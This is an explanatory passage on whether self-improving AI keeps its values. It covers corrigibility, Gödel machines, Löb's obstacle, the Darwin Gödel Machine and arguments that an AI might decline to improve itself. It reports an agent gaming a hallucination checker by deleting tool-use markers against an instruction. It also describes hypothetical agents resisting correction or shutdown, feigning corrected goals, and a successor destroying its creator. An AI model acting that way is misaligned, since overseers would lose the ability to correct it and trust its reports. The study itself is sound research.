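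A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. If that must not exceed ε, δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose losses come close to the bound, so it could not be made much lower.

An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within ε of the best choice at every step never loses more than ε. A self-modifying agent can lose more, because its first policy can meet that standard and then hand over to policies that do not. Similarly, a landlord who hardly cares what happens after he retires might sign a contract that pays well now but ruins the building the year after he leaves.

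More patient agents stay safe for longer. If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100, and an error of 1 per cent could allow a total loss only after about 459 steps. Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. Designers who care as little about the distant future as the agent does have lost almost nothing. But designers may include a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and still care a great deal about what happens at step 45.

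Imperfect knowledge has a much milder effect. Suppose the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε at any step. It then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with an agent that has the right function. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, even after a thousand rewrites. Wrong beliefs about the world and a wrong discount factor also cause losses that do not grow with time. The agent still makes the best choices according to its mistaken utility function, beliefs or discount factor, so it has no reason to make them more mistaken.

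This is value preservation with slightly bad values, and it is reassuring only if the error is small in every possible history. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would fail this test, because it would be nearly right about an ordinary day but badly wrong about the endless replay it would try to bring about. If the agent's choices are also imperfect, the exponential growth returns.

Tětek and colleagues stress that they calculated a worst case and do not expect every imperfect agent to do this badly. They assume the agent can make any modification and that nobody can correct it along the way. They also leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself if it could reason explicitly about its own tendency to make mistakes.

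### How small losses could add up

Values could also wear away through imperfect copying. As a simple illustration, separate from the calculation by Tětek and colleagues, suppose each generation passes on 99 per cent of its values to the next. After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the original values remain (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each generation passes on 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent remain. The number of generations matters as much as the quality of the copying, because about 90 per cent would also remain with 99 per cent retention if the explosion took only ten generations.

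Losses multiply like this only if each generation copies the one before it, loses the same fraction, and recovers nothing that earlier generations lost. If the builders kept a reliable record of the original values and corrected every generation against it, the hundredth generation could be as accurate as the first. Random errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Losses might also shrink as machines became better at designing successors. If the first generation lost 1 per cent and each later generation lost half as much as the one before, about 98 per cent would survive however long the process went on.

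However, a small average loss could still include the values that matter most. A generation might fail to pass on its concern for copying values accurately, which would give later generations less reason to keep the losses small. The lost 1 per cent might also be what makes the rest worth having.

To keep changes from building up, *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving a system *metagoals*, which are goals about how its goals may change. One set of metagoals steers the system toward a state in which further self-modification leaves its goals more or less the same. This relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which in its simplest form applies to a procedure that always brings two different starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating such a procedure leads to a single point. For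 example, if each revision of an agent's goals is at most half as large as the last, all the revisions together add up to at most twice the first.

Even if a contraction guarantees that the goals settle, the final goals may differ from the original ones, and they may not be good. The same proposal includes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let the goals keep changing but limit the pace, with a return to plain stability when the system is too uncertain. That would leave room for moral progress and give people more time to notice if the goals were moving in the wrong direction.

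### When the goal no longer makes sense

All of these calculations assume that the original goal will still make sense to the later machine, which the physicist Max Tegmark doubts. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he grants that Omohundro's argument sounds plausible, since few people would accept an IQ-raising brain implant if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But an agent also has reason to improve its understanding of the world, and in doing so it can discover that its goal was confused.

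Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by making people more compassionate and increasing church attendance. It then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls do not exist. The AI has preserved the wording of its goal exactly, but it no longer knows what to do. Tegmark suspects that goals which sound more sensible, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life, might have the same problem.

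Theorem 16 does not help with goals about souls. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function scores histories of actions and percepts, which remain well defined whatever the agent comes to believe. But if an AI with a goal about souls concludes that no possible future contains a saved soul, all of its options get the same score. Any change to its goal is then as good as any other by the old standard, so the AI has no reason to protect that goal.

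Designers could try to avoid this by defining goals only in terms of physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, which Tegmark expects to stay well defined however intelligent the machine becomes. But he knows of no such goal that would guarantee humanity's survival. People are not the best arrangement of matter for maximising any physical quantity, so a superintelligence with such a goal could probably achieve it better without them.

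A rule for reinterpreting goals looks more promising. Many people who stop believing in souls still care about the dying and express that concern in other ways, such as sitting with a patient through the night. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more was meant to handle cases like this. But any such rule has to specify which new concept should replace the old one, and people who lose the same belief often disagree about that.

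Tegmark also argues that an AI might understand its goal and subvert it anyway. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people who understand this use contraceptives. He suggests that an AI might likewise find the goal its designers gave it banal.

The comparison better supports the worry that an AI will never acquire its designers' goal than the worry that it will acquire that goal and later abandon it. As Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal only to their own jumble of preferences, not to the genetic goal. They want sex, affection and perhaps two children, and contraception helps them get what they want. Evolution never made "have as many descendants as possible" one of their values, so they never had that value to abandon. In the same way, an AI might acquire a different goal from the one its designers intended and then carefully preserve it, which would be a failure of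 alignment but not of value preservation.

Tegmark's evidence from growing up is a stronger challenge to Omohundro. People often change their goals dramatically as they learn, and Tegmark suggests that more intelligent people may be more inclined to do so. People don't have an explicit utility function or choose most of these changes in advance, so they are not realistic agents in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. An AI that learned its values gradually from experience might not be one either, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

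### The cost of success

An agent that protects its goals will protect them from its designers too. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Even if the agent is certain that they made a mistake, it judges the proposed correction by U, and the correction scores badly. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and perhaps to behave as if it already had U* until it is too powerful to correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their realistic agents, since the feature that stops the cleaning robot from ruining its own utility function also gives it a reason to stop an engineer from repairing that function.

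Machines meant to learn their values have a similar problem. If they learn by replacing an initial utility function with better ones, a realistic agent would rather modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the choice by its initial function, and keeping that function scores higher.

Soares and colleagues reject some obvious remedies. If designers penalised deception, the agent would have reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal could also fail, because it might be uncertain about the facts but still committed to a mistaken instruction. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and to find out what satisfies them, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants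 work better and still resist when people tried to switch it off to avoid being drugged.

They then study the simplest kind of correction, an off switch. The agent should shut down when someone presses the switch, and should neither prevent people from pressing it nor cause them to. It should build only successors that also obey the switch. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal.

Suppose the cleaning robot expects 6 points if it carries on, and the designers give it a reward for shutting down when someone presses the switch. If the reward is 2, the robot will give up some cleaning to keep people away from the switch. If the reward is 9, it will try to get them to press it, and might frighten them on purpose. A reward of exactly 6 removes both incentives, but the robot's prospects keep changing, so the reward has to change with them. A method called utility indifference does this by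 adding a correction to the shutdown reward, so that the robot always expects as much from being switched off as from carrying on.

The robot then has no reason to fight over the switch, but it also plans as if nobody will ever press it. If it builds ten smaller robots to help with the cleaning, and giving them off switches would take an extra minute, it will leave the switches out. Any harm the helpers would do after the switch was pressed doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the correction fully offsets it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent would not sacrifice even the smallest part of its ordinary goal to make its successors obey a shutdown command. In an intelligence explosion, people might therefore be able to switch off the first generation but not later ones.

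The method can also give the robot a reason to arrange for the switch to be pressed. Suppose the robot gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Because the robot plans only for the case where the switch stays unpressed, it now expects 10, so it will build the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more dangerous setting, an agent might arrange to do something terrible whenever it had bad luck, so that people would switch it off.

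Some of these problems may come from treating correction as an interruption to the agent's real goal. Omohundro's argument applies to whatever an agent values, so an agent that valued staying open to correction would have reason to protect that openness and pass it on. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to construct goals that accept updates. It defines a goal as recursively corrigible if the goal is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. An agent with such a goal would preserve corrigibility in itself and in the agents it creates, while letting people change everything else.

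Such a goal is easier to define than to give to a machine. Soares and colleagues could not say how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors correctable. If it puts in too little, people lose control within a generation, but if it must prioritize correctability above everything else, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking its off switch. It also matters whose corrections the agent accepts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. The survey calls it an unsolved problem to design agents that accept legitimate correction but refuse to be misused.

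An agent could also become hard to correct without resisting correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes which make an agent better at its present task can damage its ability to learn from later feedback. If it can expand or reshape its own learning system without limit, it may reach a point where no finite number of corrections teaches it anything general. A cleaning robot in this condition might accept correction for throwing away a child's drawing and still throw away the next one.

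## Proving or testing each rewrite: the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that uses mathematical proof to judge changes to itself. The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its objective better than carrying on as before. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

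### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine starts with a program that deals with the world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It may eventually rewrite both. Its designers also supply a utility function, u. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step, t, to the last step of its life, T:

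u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value.

The designers then write axioms that let the machine reason about itself. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, the resources each computation uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function and the machine's initial software. Software can contain a full description of itself, just as a program can print its own text.

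A rewrite takes three steps:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software and a proof about it. Every line of the proof must be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory or a consequence of earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in.
2. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem". This states that u would be higher if the machine switched to the replacement at a certain time than if it kept its present software and went on searching.
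3. If the proof does end this way, and there is still time to switch, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The Gödel machine only has to prove which option is better, not by how much. Schmidhuber suggests it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the new code.

The alternative in step 2 is to keep searching, so the machine doesn't automatically make the first improvement it finds. If a rewrite today would hinder a much better one that the searcher could expect to find tomorrow, waiting would have the higher utility, and the machine could not prove that it should rewrite now. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for another. He calls such rewrites globally optimal. He also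 argues that the proof covers later rewrites, because the value of new software includes the value of the changes it goes on to make.

The searcher gives more time to shorter proof-writing programs. In phase i, it runs each program of l bits, where l is at most i, for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. A three-bit program gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. The whole search takes roughly 2ˡ times as long as the best program would take alone, where l is that program's length. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors like this when they study how running times grow, and in that sense the search is as fast as any. But if the right program is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second could need some 40,000 years to find a program that runs for a single step. The machine may eventually speed up its searcher, but it has to use the slow one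 to find the first proof that lets it do so.

### What the proof protects

The machine may rewrite even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better by the standard of the old one. Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that would install a "bogus" function with enormous rewards. The machine would reject it, because those rewards have no value under the present function. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the machine is therefore a realistic agent.

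The exceptions to Omohundro's argument still apply, so the machine might adopt a desire for revenge if it could prove that this would deter its rivals.

Theorem 4.1 holds for any utility function that designers can write down formally, and the design includes no check on whether the objective is worth having. If the function counted paperclips, the machine would prove that each rewrite led to more paperclips, and its thousandth version would pursue them as faithfully as its first.

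The Gödel machine also doesn't protect anything that its objective omits. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action for ever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Elsewhere he suggests that a Gödel machine is "conscious" in the technical sense that it can inspect and change all of its own behaviour. By that definition, this machine would have deleted its own consciousness because its objective gave no reason to keep it. Many philosophers would reject the definition, but a machine could lose the capacity for experience in the same way if its objective did not mention that capacity. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove does no harm, as measured by its objective. In that version, anything the objective omits could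 change even if the rewrite brought no gain.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. For example, they could include a load limit of ten tonnes for a bridge that can bear only five, without contradicting one another. The machine might then prove that its best option is to send an eight-tonne lorry across.

Even with true axioms, the machine will miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore rewrites that are good but that it can't prove are good. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists. But his reply works only for people who also insist on proof, and engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove are improvements.

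### Löb's theorem and the trouble with equal successors

Suppose a machine controls a dam and may act only if it can prove that its action is safe, meaning that the action will never lead to a flood in the town below. It considers building a faster machine that would take over and follow the same rule. It must first prove that building the new machine is safe.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) asks how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The agent cannot do this by working out everything a future version will do, because if it could, it would hardly need a more intelligent version. The title refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what a much smarter mind would do.

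The old machine can prove that the new one will open a gate only after proving that doing so is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows that this isn't enough, even though both machines use the same axioms and rules.

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference, and suppose that T includes ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could list its axioms. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which Gödel showed how to express in arithmetic. Löb's theorem is then:

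If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it proves anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose that T proved □φ → φ but did not prove φ. Then adding "φ is false" to T would give a consistent theory. This enlarged theory would prove that T does not prove φ, since □φ would imply φ, which it takes to be false. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out.

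In the dam example, suppose that opening every gate in a storm would flood the town, and that T proves this. To approve the new machine, the old one must prove that the new one will never open every gate in a storm. It therefore has to prove that T contains no proof that doing so is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that T fails to prove something is also a proof that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the old machine cannot approve the new one.

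The old machine can't meet its own standard of proof, even if nothing suggests that T is faulty. For the same reason, it can't prove in general that its own actions next week will be safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling agents", which approve successors much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for agents that reason by strict logic, trusting a successor means being able to prove that everything it concludes will be true.

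The obstacle may also limit how often a Gödel machine can rewrite itself. Schmidhuber answers the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by pointing out that the proof of the first rewrite already covers them. But if the new software includes a new proof searcher of equal strength, its value depends on whether the rewrites it proves good really are good, and the machine may be unable to prove that they are. If a rewrite leaves the searcher alone and improves only the program that deals with the world, the difficulty may cancel out, because the same searcher would run whether or not the machine made the rewrite. This doesn't refute Theorem 4.1, which is only about rewrites that the machine does prove useful, but there may be far fewer of them than Schmidhuber hoped.

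### A chain of three machines

Designers might try adding an axiom to T saying that whatever the enlarged theory proves is true. The enlarged theory would then prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, where □φ now means that the enlarged theory proves φ. By Löb's theorem, it would prove every φ, including the statement that it is safe to flood the town.

It is much safer to add an axiom about what the original theory, T₀, proves. The designers can make a stronger theory, T₁, by adding the axiom that if T₀ proves an action is safe, the action is safe. They can make T₂ by adding the same axiom about T₁.

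Suppose machine A builds machine B, and B builds machine C. Building a machine also counts as an action, and it is safe only if neither the new machine nor any of its successors will ever flood the town.

| Machine | Theory it reasons in | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | Machines that reason in T₁ or T₀ |
| B | T₁ | Machines that reason in T₀ |
| C | T₀ | None that reason in T₀ or a stronger theory |

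B knows that C will open a gate only if T₀ proves that opening it is safe. The extra rule in T₁ lets B conclude that any gate C opens is safe to open, so B can prove that building C is safe.

A knows that B will take an action, including building C, only if T₁ proves the action safe. The extra rule in T₂ lets A conclude that everything B does will be safe, so A can approve B without knowing anything about C's design.

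C can still prove that particular gates are safe to open. But T₀ has no rule about its own proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents C from deriving such a rule. C therefore can't approve a fourth machine that reasons in T₀, even an exact copy of itself.

In a line of 100 machines, the first would need a theory with 99 extra layers. Designers could easily write these down, and the later machines would be no worse at hydraulics, because the extra rules are only about proofs. But the designers would have to decide in advance how many generations the explosion could have. The last machine would probably be the most powerful, and it would have to either stop improving or continue without the kind of proof that justified building it.

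### Ways round the obstacle

Attempts to give machines more trust in their successors can cause a different problem, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* examines agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, naive approaches either allow this procrastination or fail to justify obviously safe rewrites.

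Suppose the dam machine has to replace a rusty gate and can do it on any day. On Monday, it reasons that on Tuesday it will either replace the gate or prove that it will do so later. Because it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that the gate will be replaced either way, and it puts off the job. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never replaces the gate.

Designers could instead have one fixed proof checker examine every action by every generation, so that no machine has to verify its successor. No machine would be allowed to rewrite the checker. Checking a proof is much quicker than finding one, as Schmidhuber notes, so a simple checker might keep up with very advanced machines. People would have to trust the axioms, and no generation could improve the checker. The arrangement would fail if a later machine found a way to act without submitting a proof.

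Another approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would keep their properties over time. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, which roughly tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in. An agent that maximises expected utility can build a successor if it expects the results to be good enough on average, without having to prove that every conclusion the successor might reach is true.

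This still requires the agent to predict its successor's choices reasonably well. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that makes an error of up to ε about which future choices will be best. The error doesn't grow over the course of the argument, so no self-modification should look more than ε better than making no change. This is encouraging, given Tětek and colleagues' result that losses from imperfect choices can grow exponentially. But the error must shrink toward zero as the agent learns, and the bound must hold uniformly across the situations that different self-modifications would create. The argument doesn't guarantee that any real agent would meet these conditions.

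### Using a score instead of a proof

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine before powerful language-model agents arrived, and that later systems tested their changes instead of requiring proof.

To replace proofs with tests, designers need a score to decide which changes to keep. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, models a system that uses its current program to write another and keeps the new one only if it has a better score. The model's ideal score is the average number of attempts a program needs to reach the best program, so lower is better. For example, a program with a three-in-four chance of writing the best one at each attempt has a score of 4/3.

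In Wang's simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of attempts needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs. But Wang had to calculate the scores beforehand, which took longer than examining every program. A practical system has to use a score that takes less computation, and that score may not reflect how good a program is at producing better ones.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test each rewrite on coding benchmarks, standard sets of programming tasks that a computer can mark. They reason that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because it rewrites itself by editing code. This assumption is reasonable for their system, though fixing someone else's software takes a somewhat different skill from thinking of a better design for oneself.

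The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most experiments) and software that gives the model instructions and tools. At first, the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It can rewrite this software but not the language model.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent runs properly and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents that do well go on to longer tests.

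Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, agents fix problems in existing Python software, and on Polyglot, they write programs in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, subset of tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
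| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Many of the improvements were practical. The agents learned to replace specific text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

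The 50-task Polyglot result probably overstates the best agent's ability. A score on so few tasks can easily be off by six or seven points by chance, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. This may explain why the best agent scored 38.0 per cent on those tasks but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Even so, it scored more than twice as high as the starting agent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot, which is good evidence that it had not just learned the quirks of one test.

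Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. When the starting agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a system that accepted only rewrites with an immediate gain would have abandoned that line.

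The experiment provides little evidence about value drift because the language model never changed, so any values it had stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will retrain the model itself, which could also change its values.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to address a fault in the language model. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes produced false records of using its tools. For example, it might write a command and a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything.

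Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a score from 0 to 2 for how well it avoided imitating tool use. The agent's software added markers to its records whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model wrote the same markers in its own text, a checking program counted this as imitating tool use. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents during self-modification.

After 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67, partly because its ancestors had developed ways to find and remove invented tool results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program had nothing to find even though the model could still invent tool results.

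The agent may not have intended to cheat. Its new code recorded the same events in a tidier format, which a human programmer might have done for innocent reasons. But the change raised its score regardless of intent, and a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one over the one that had made real progress.

Agents exploited the score less often when they couldn't see how the checking program worked. But hiding the program may not work against a more capable agent, which could guess what the test measures. Hiding it would also be harder if agents were allowed to improve the test.

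In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts to limit the computing needed, and suggest that later versions could improve them too. Pu and colleagues warn that when systems such as Hyperagents revise their own improvement procedure, earlier checks may no longer be valid. They also warn that if a system can also modify its auditing or its means of undoing changes, people may lose the ability to correct it.

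*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent on its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, rather than on its own performance alone. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea that a rewrite should be good for the rewrites that follow it. It does not solve the problem of the missing markers, because if an agent passed the trick on to its descendants, the whole clade would score well.

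### What proofs and tests can each preserve

A proof covers every situation that the axioms describe, including ones nobody has thought to test, while a test covers only a sample. Suppose a rewrite makes an agent do something harmful in one task out of every thousand. A test of 200 randomly chosen tasks has about an 82 per cent chance of missing the harm (0.999²⁰⁰). Testers would need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the harm appeared once in 200 tasks and counted as a failure, it would lower the score by only half a percentage point, which a small improvement elsewhere could hide.

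Testing on more tasks does not help if the harm has no effect on the score. If a benchmark checks only whether a program works, an agent that writes working but insecure programs will get full marks however many tasks there are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent's misalignment worse. They suggest adding such properties to the benchmark, which would help with the properties that people know how to measure.

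Proof is better than testing only if designers can describe the world precisely enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a new tool for running tests, which might help one language model and confuse another. An engineer can find out by trying it, but nobody has axioms from which to prove how a large language model will respond. The Gödel machine's guarantee is much stronger than a benchmark result, but it may never apply to the systems people build.

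A proof would not have prevented the trick with the markers either. Suppose a Gödel machine's utility function had been the score for avoiding invented tool use. The machine could have correctly proved that removing the markers would give it a perfect score, and then removed them. The written objective was wrong from the start, and a proof would only have ensured that the machine pursued it. As with the cleaning robot's dirt sensor, designers would need an objective based on what actually happened rather than on the readings.

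A more practical design might combine proofs and tests. Proving that a rewrite will make an agent better is very hard, but proving that it leaves a particular file untouched can be much easier. Designers could require proof that a rewrite doesn't change the agent's off switch or the code that records what the agent does, and rely on tests for everything else. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate the rest and halt it.

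They also ran their agents in isolated environments and kept a record of every change, so once someone noticed a flaw, people could trace it to the rewrite that introduced it and go back to an earlier version. Pu and colleagues find that researchers studying systems with revised improvement procedures have paid more attention to gains in ability than to whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene effectively.

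## An AI that declines to improve itself: Peter Salib's argument

An AI could decide not to build a successor if it can neither prove nor adequately test that the successor would share its values. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. People have reason to fear a far more capable machine, because its goals may differ from theirs and it would be better at achieving its own. An AI considering whether to build such a machine, or become one, has the same reason to fear it.

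If agents protect their goals, as Omohundro argues, an AI has a reason to decline an improvement that might change its goals. Writers on AI risk usually assume instead that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib describes AIs as having fears and reasons, but he says his argument works even if they only act as if they do.

### A copied goal and a shared objective

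Salib imagines an AI, AI1, that makes paperclips and could build a more capable one, AI2. AI1 might simply copy its objective into AI2, an option people lack because they have never managed to write down their own values. But the copy could still conflict with the original. Suppose each machine gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. The two then compete for the same steel, even though their objectives are worded identically. If AI1 was making 1,000 clips a day, and AI2 takes all the steel and makes 10,000, the world gets ten times as many clips but AI1 scores nothing.

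Salib expects most AIs to have goals that refer to the AI itself in this way, because training has to reward an AI for what it does. Rewarding it every time anyone in the world made a clip would teach it very little. But an AI rewarded for making clips might still learn to care that clips exist, whoever makes them, and it would then welcome AI2's extra output.

AI1 could remove the rivalry by making AI2 optimise the same function, run on the same hardware and store its score in the same place. The two would then share a single score, whether they ran side by side or AI1 retrained itself to become AI2.

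However, AI1 may not care about the score. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training, instead of the objective its designers wrote. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

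Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into clips. AI2 might discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. AI2 would score higher on the same written objective, but it would not preserve AI1's values. By AI1's standards, it would be wasting metal. AI1 might try to stop AI2, and AI2, foreseeing this, might destroy AI1 first.

Salib gives three reasons to expect this kind of mismatch. Many goals besides the intended one earn reward in training, and training reinforces whichever one the AI happens to pursue first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. Finally, developers discard AIs that visibly tamper with their own reward, which selects against AIs that pursue reward directly.

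AI1 could not easily copy its real goals into AI2 either, because they are spread across billions of learned numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.

That may overstate the similarity. AI1 could run thousands of copies of itself to judge AI2's behaviour and reward what they approved of, instead of training AI2 on the original objective. It could also test changes on copies of itself and delete the failures, which people cannot do with their own minds. These options might make AI1's problem easier than the one people face, but they would not remove it, because AI2 might still learn to please the judges without sharing their values.

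### When the risk is worth taking

An AI that cannot guarantee its successor's values has a reason to hesitate, but it might still build one. Suppose AI1 values staying as it is at 10, a successor that shares its values at 100, and one that doesn't at 0. If p is the chance that its values survive, building the successor is worth 100p, so AI1 should decline only if p is below 10 per cent. If a successor that shares its values would be worth only 12, AI1 should decline unless p is above about 83 per cent. An AI that could always use more resources therefore has more reason to take the risk than one that has nearly achieved its goal.

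The AI's decision also depends on what will happen if it does nothing. Salib points out that when people develop a better model, they are likely to stop running the old one. If AI1 expects people to replace it soon with a machine whose goals it cannot influence, staying as it is may be worth almost nothing to it. Almost any chance of a successor that shares its goals would then be worth taking. Salib's argument therefore works best for an AI that is safe from replacement and in no hurry.

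### Gans's model of power

The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already argued that a paperclip maker might restrain itself. In his model, each person has a strength s between 0 and 1, and the strong can take everything that weaker people own. Let f(s) be the resources of people with strength s, and c(y) the cost to an AI of reaching strength y. An AI that reaches strength y is left with:

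∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

In Gans's version of the paperclip catastrophe, a little more strength always gains the AI more resources than it uses up, so the AI keeps getting stronger until it has taken everything. For example, if f(s) = 10 and c(y) = 4y², a strength of 0.5 leaves the AI with 5 − 1 = 4 units of resources, and a strength of 1 leaves it with 10 − 4 = 6.

He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI starts with no strength of its own, so the specialist would soon be able to take its resources and would use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on.

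Salib instead describes the second assumption as a claim that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem, a possibility Gans discusses separately. Gans considers a specialist whose goal is to gather resources and give them to the paperclip AI. The specialist might never be certain that it had gathered enough power, so it could keep spending resources that the paperclip AI wanted for clips.

Gans predicts less restraint than Salib does. The AI he describes would still switch on research specialists, because he assumes they cannot seize anything. But research and power are hard to separate, because an AI that studies cheaper ways to get steel might discover how to break into a steelworks' computers.

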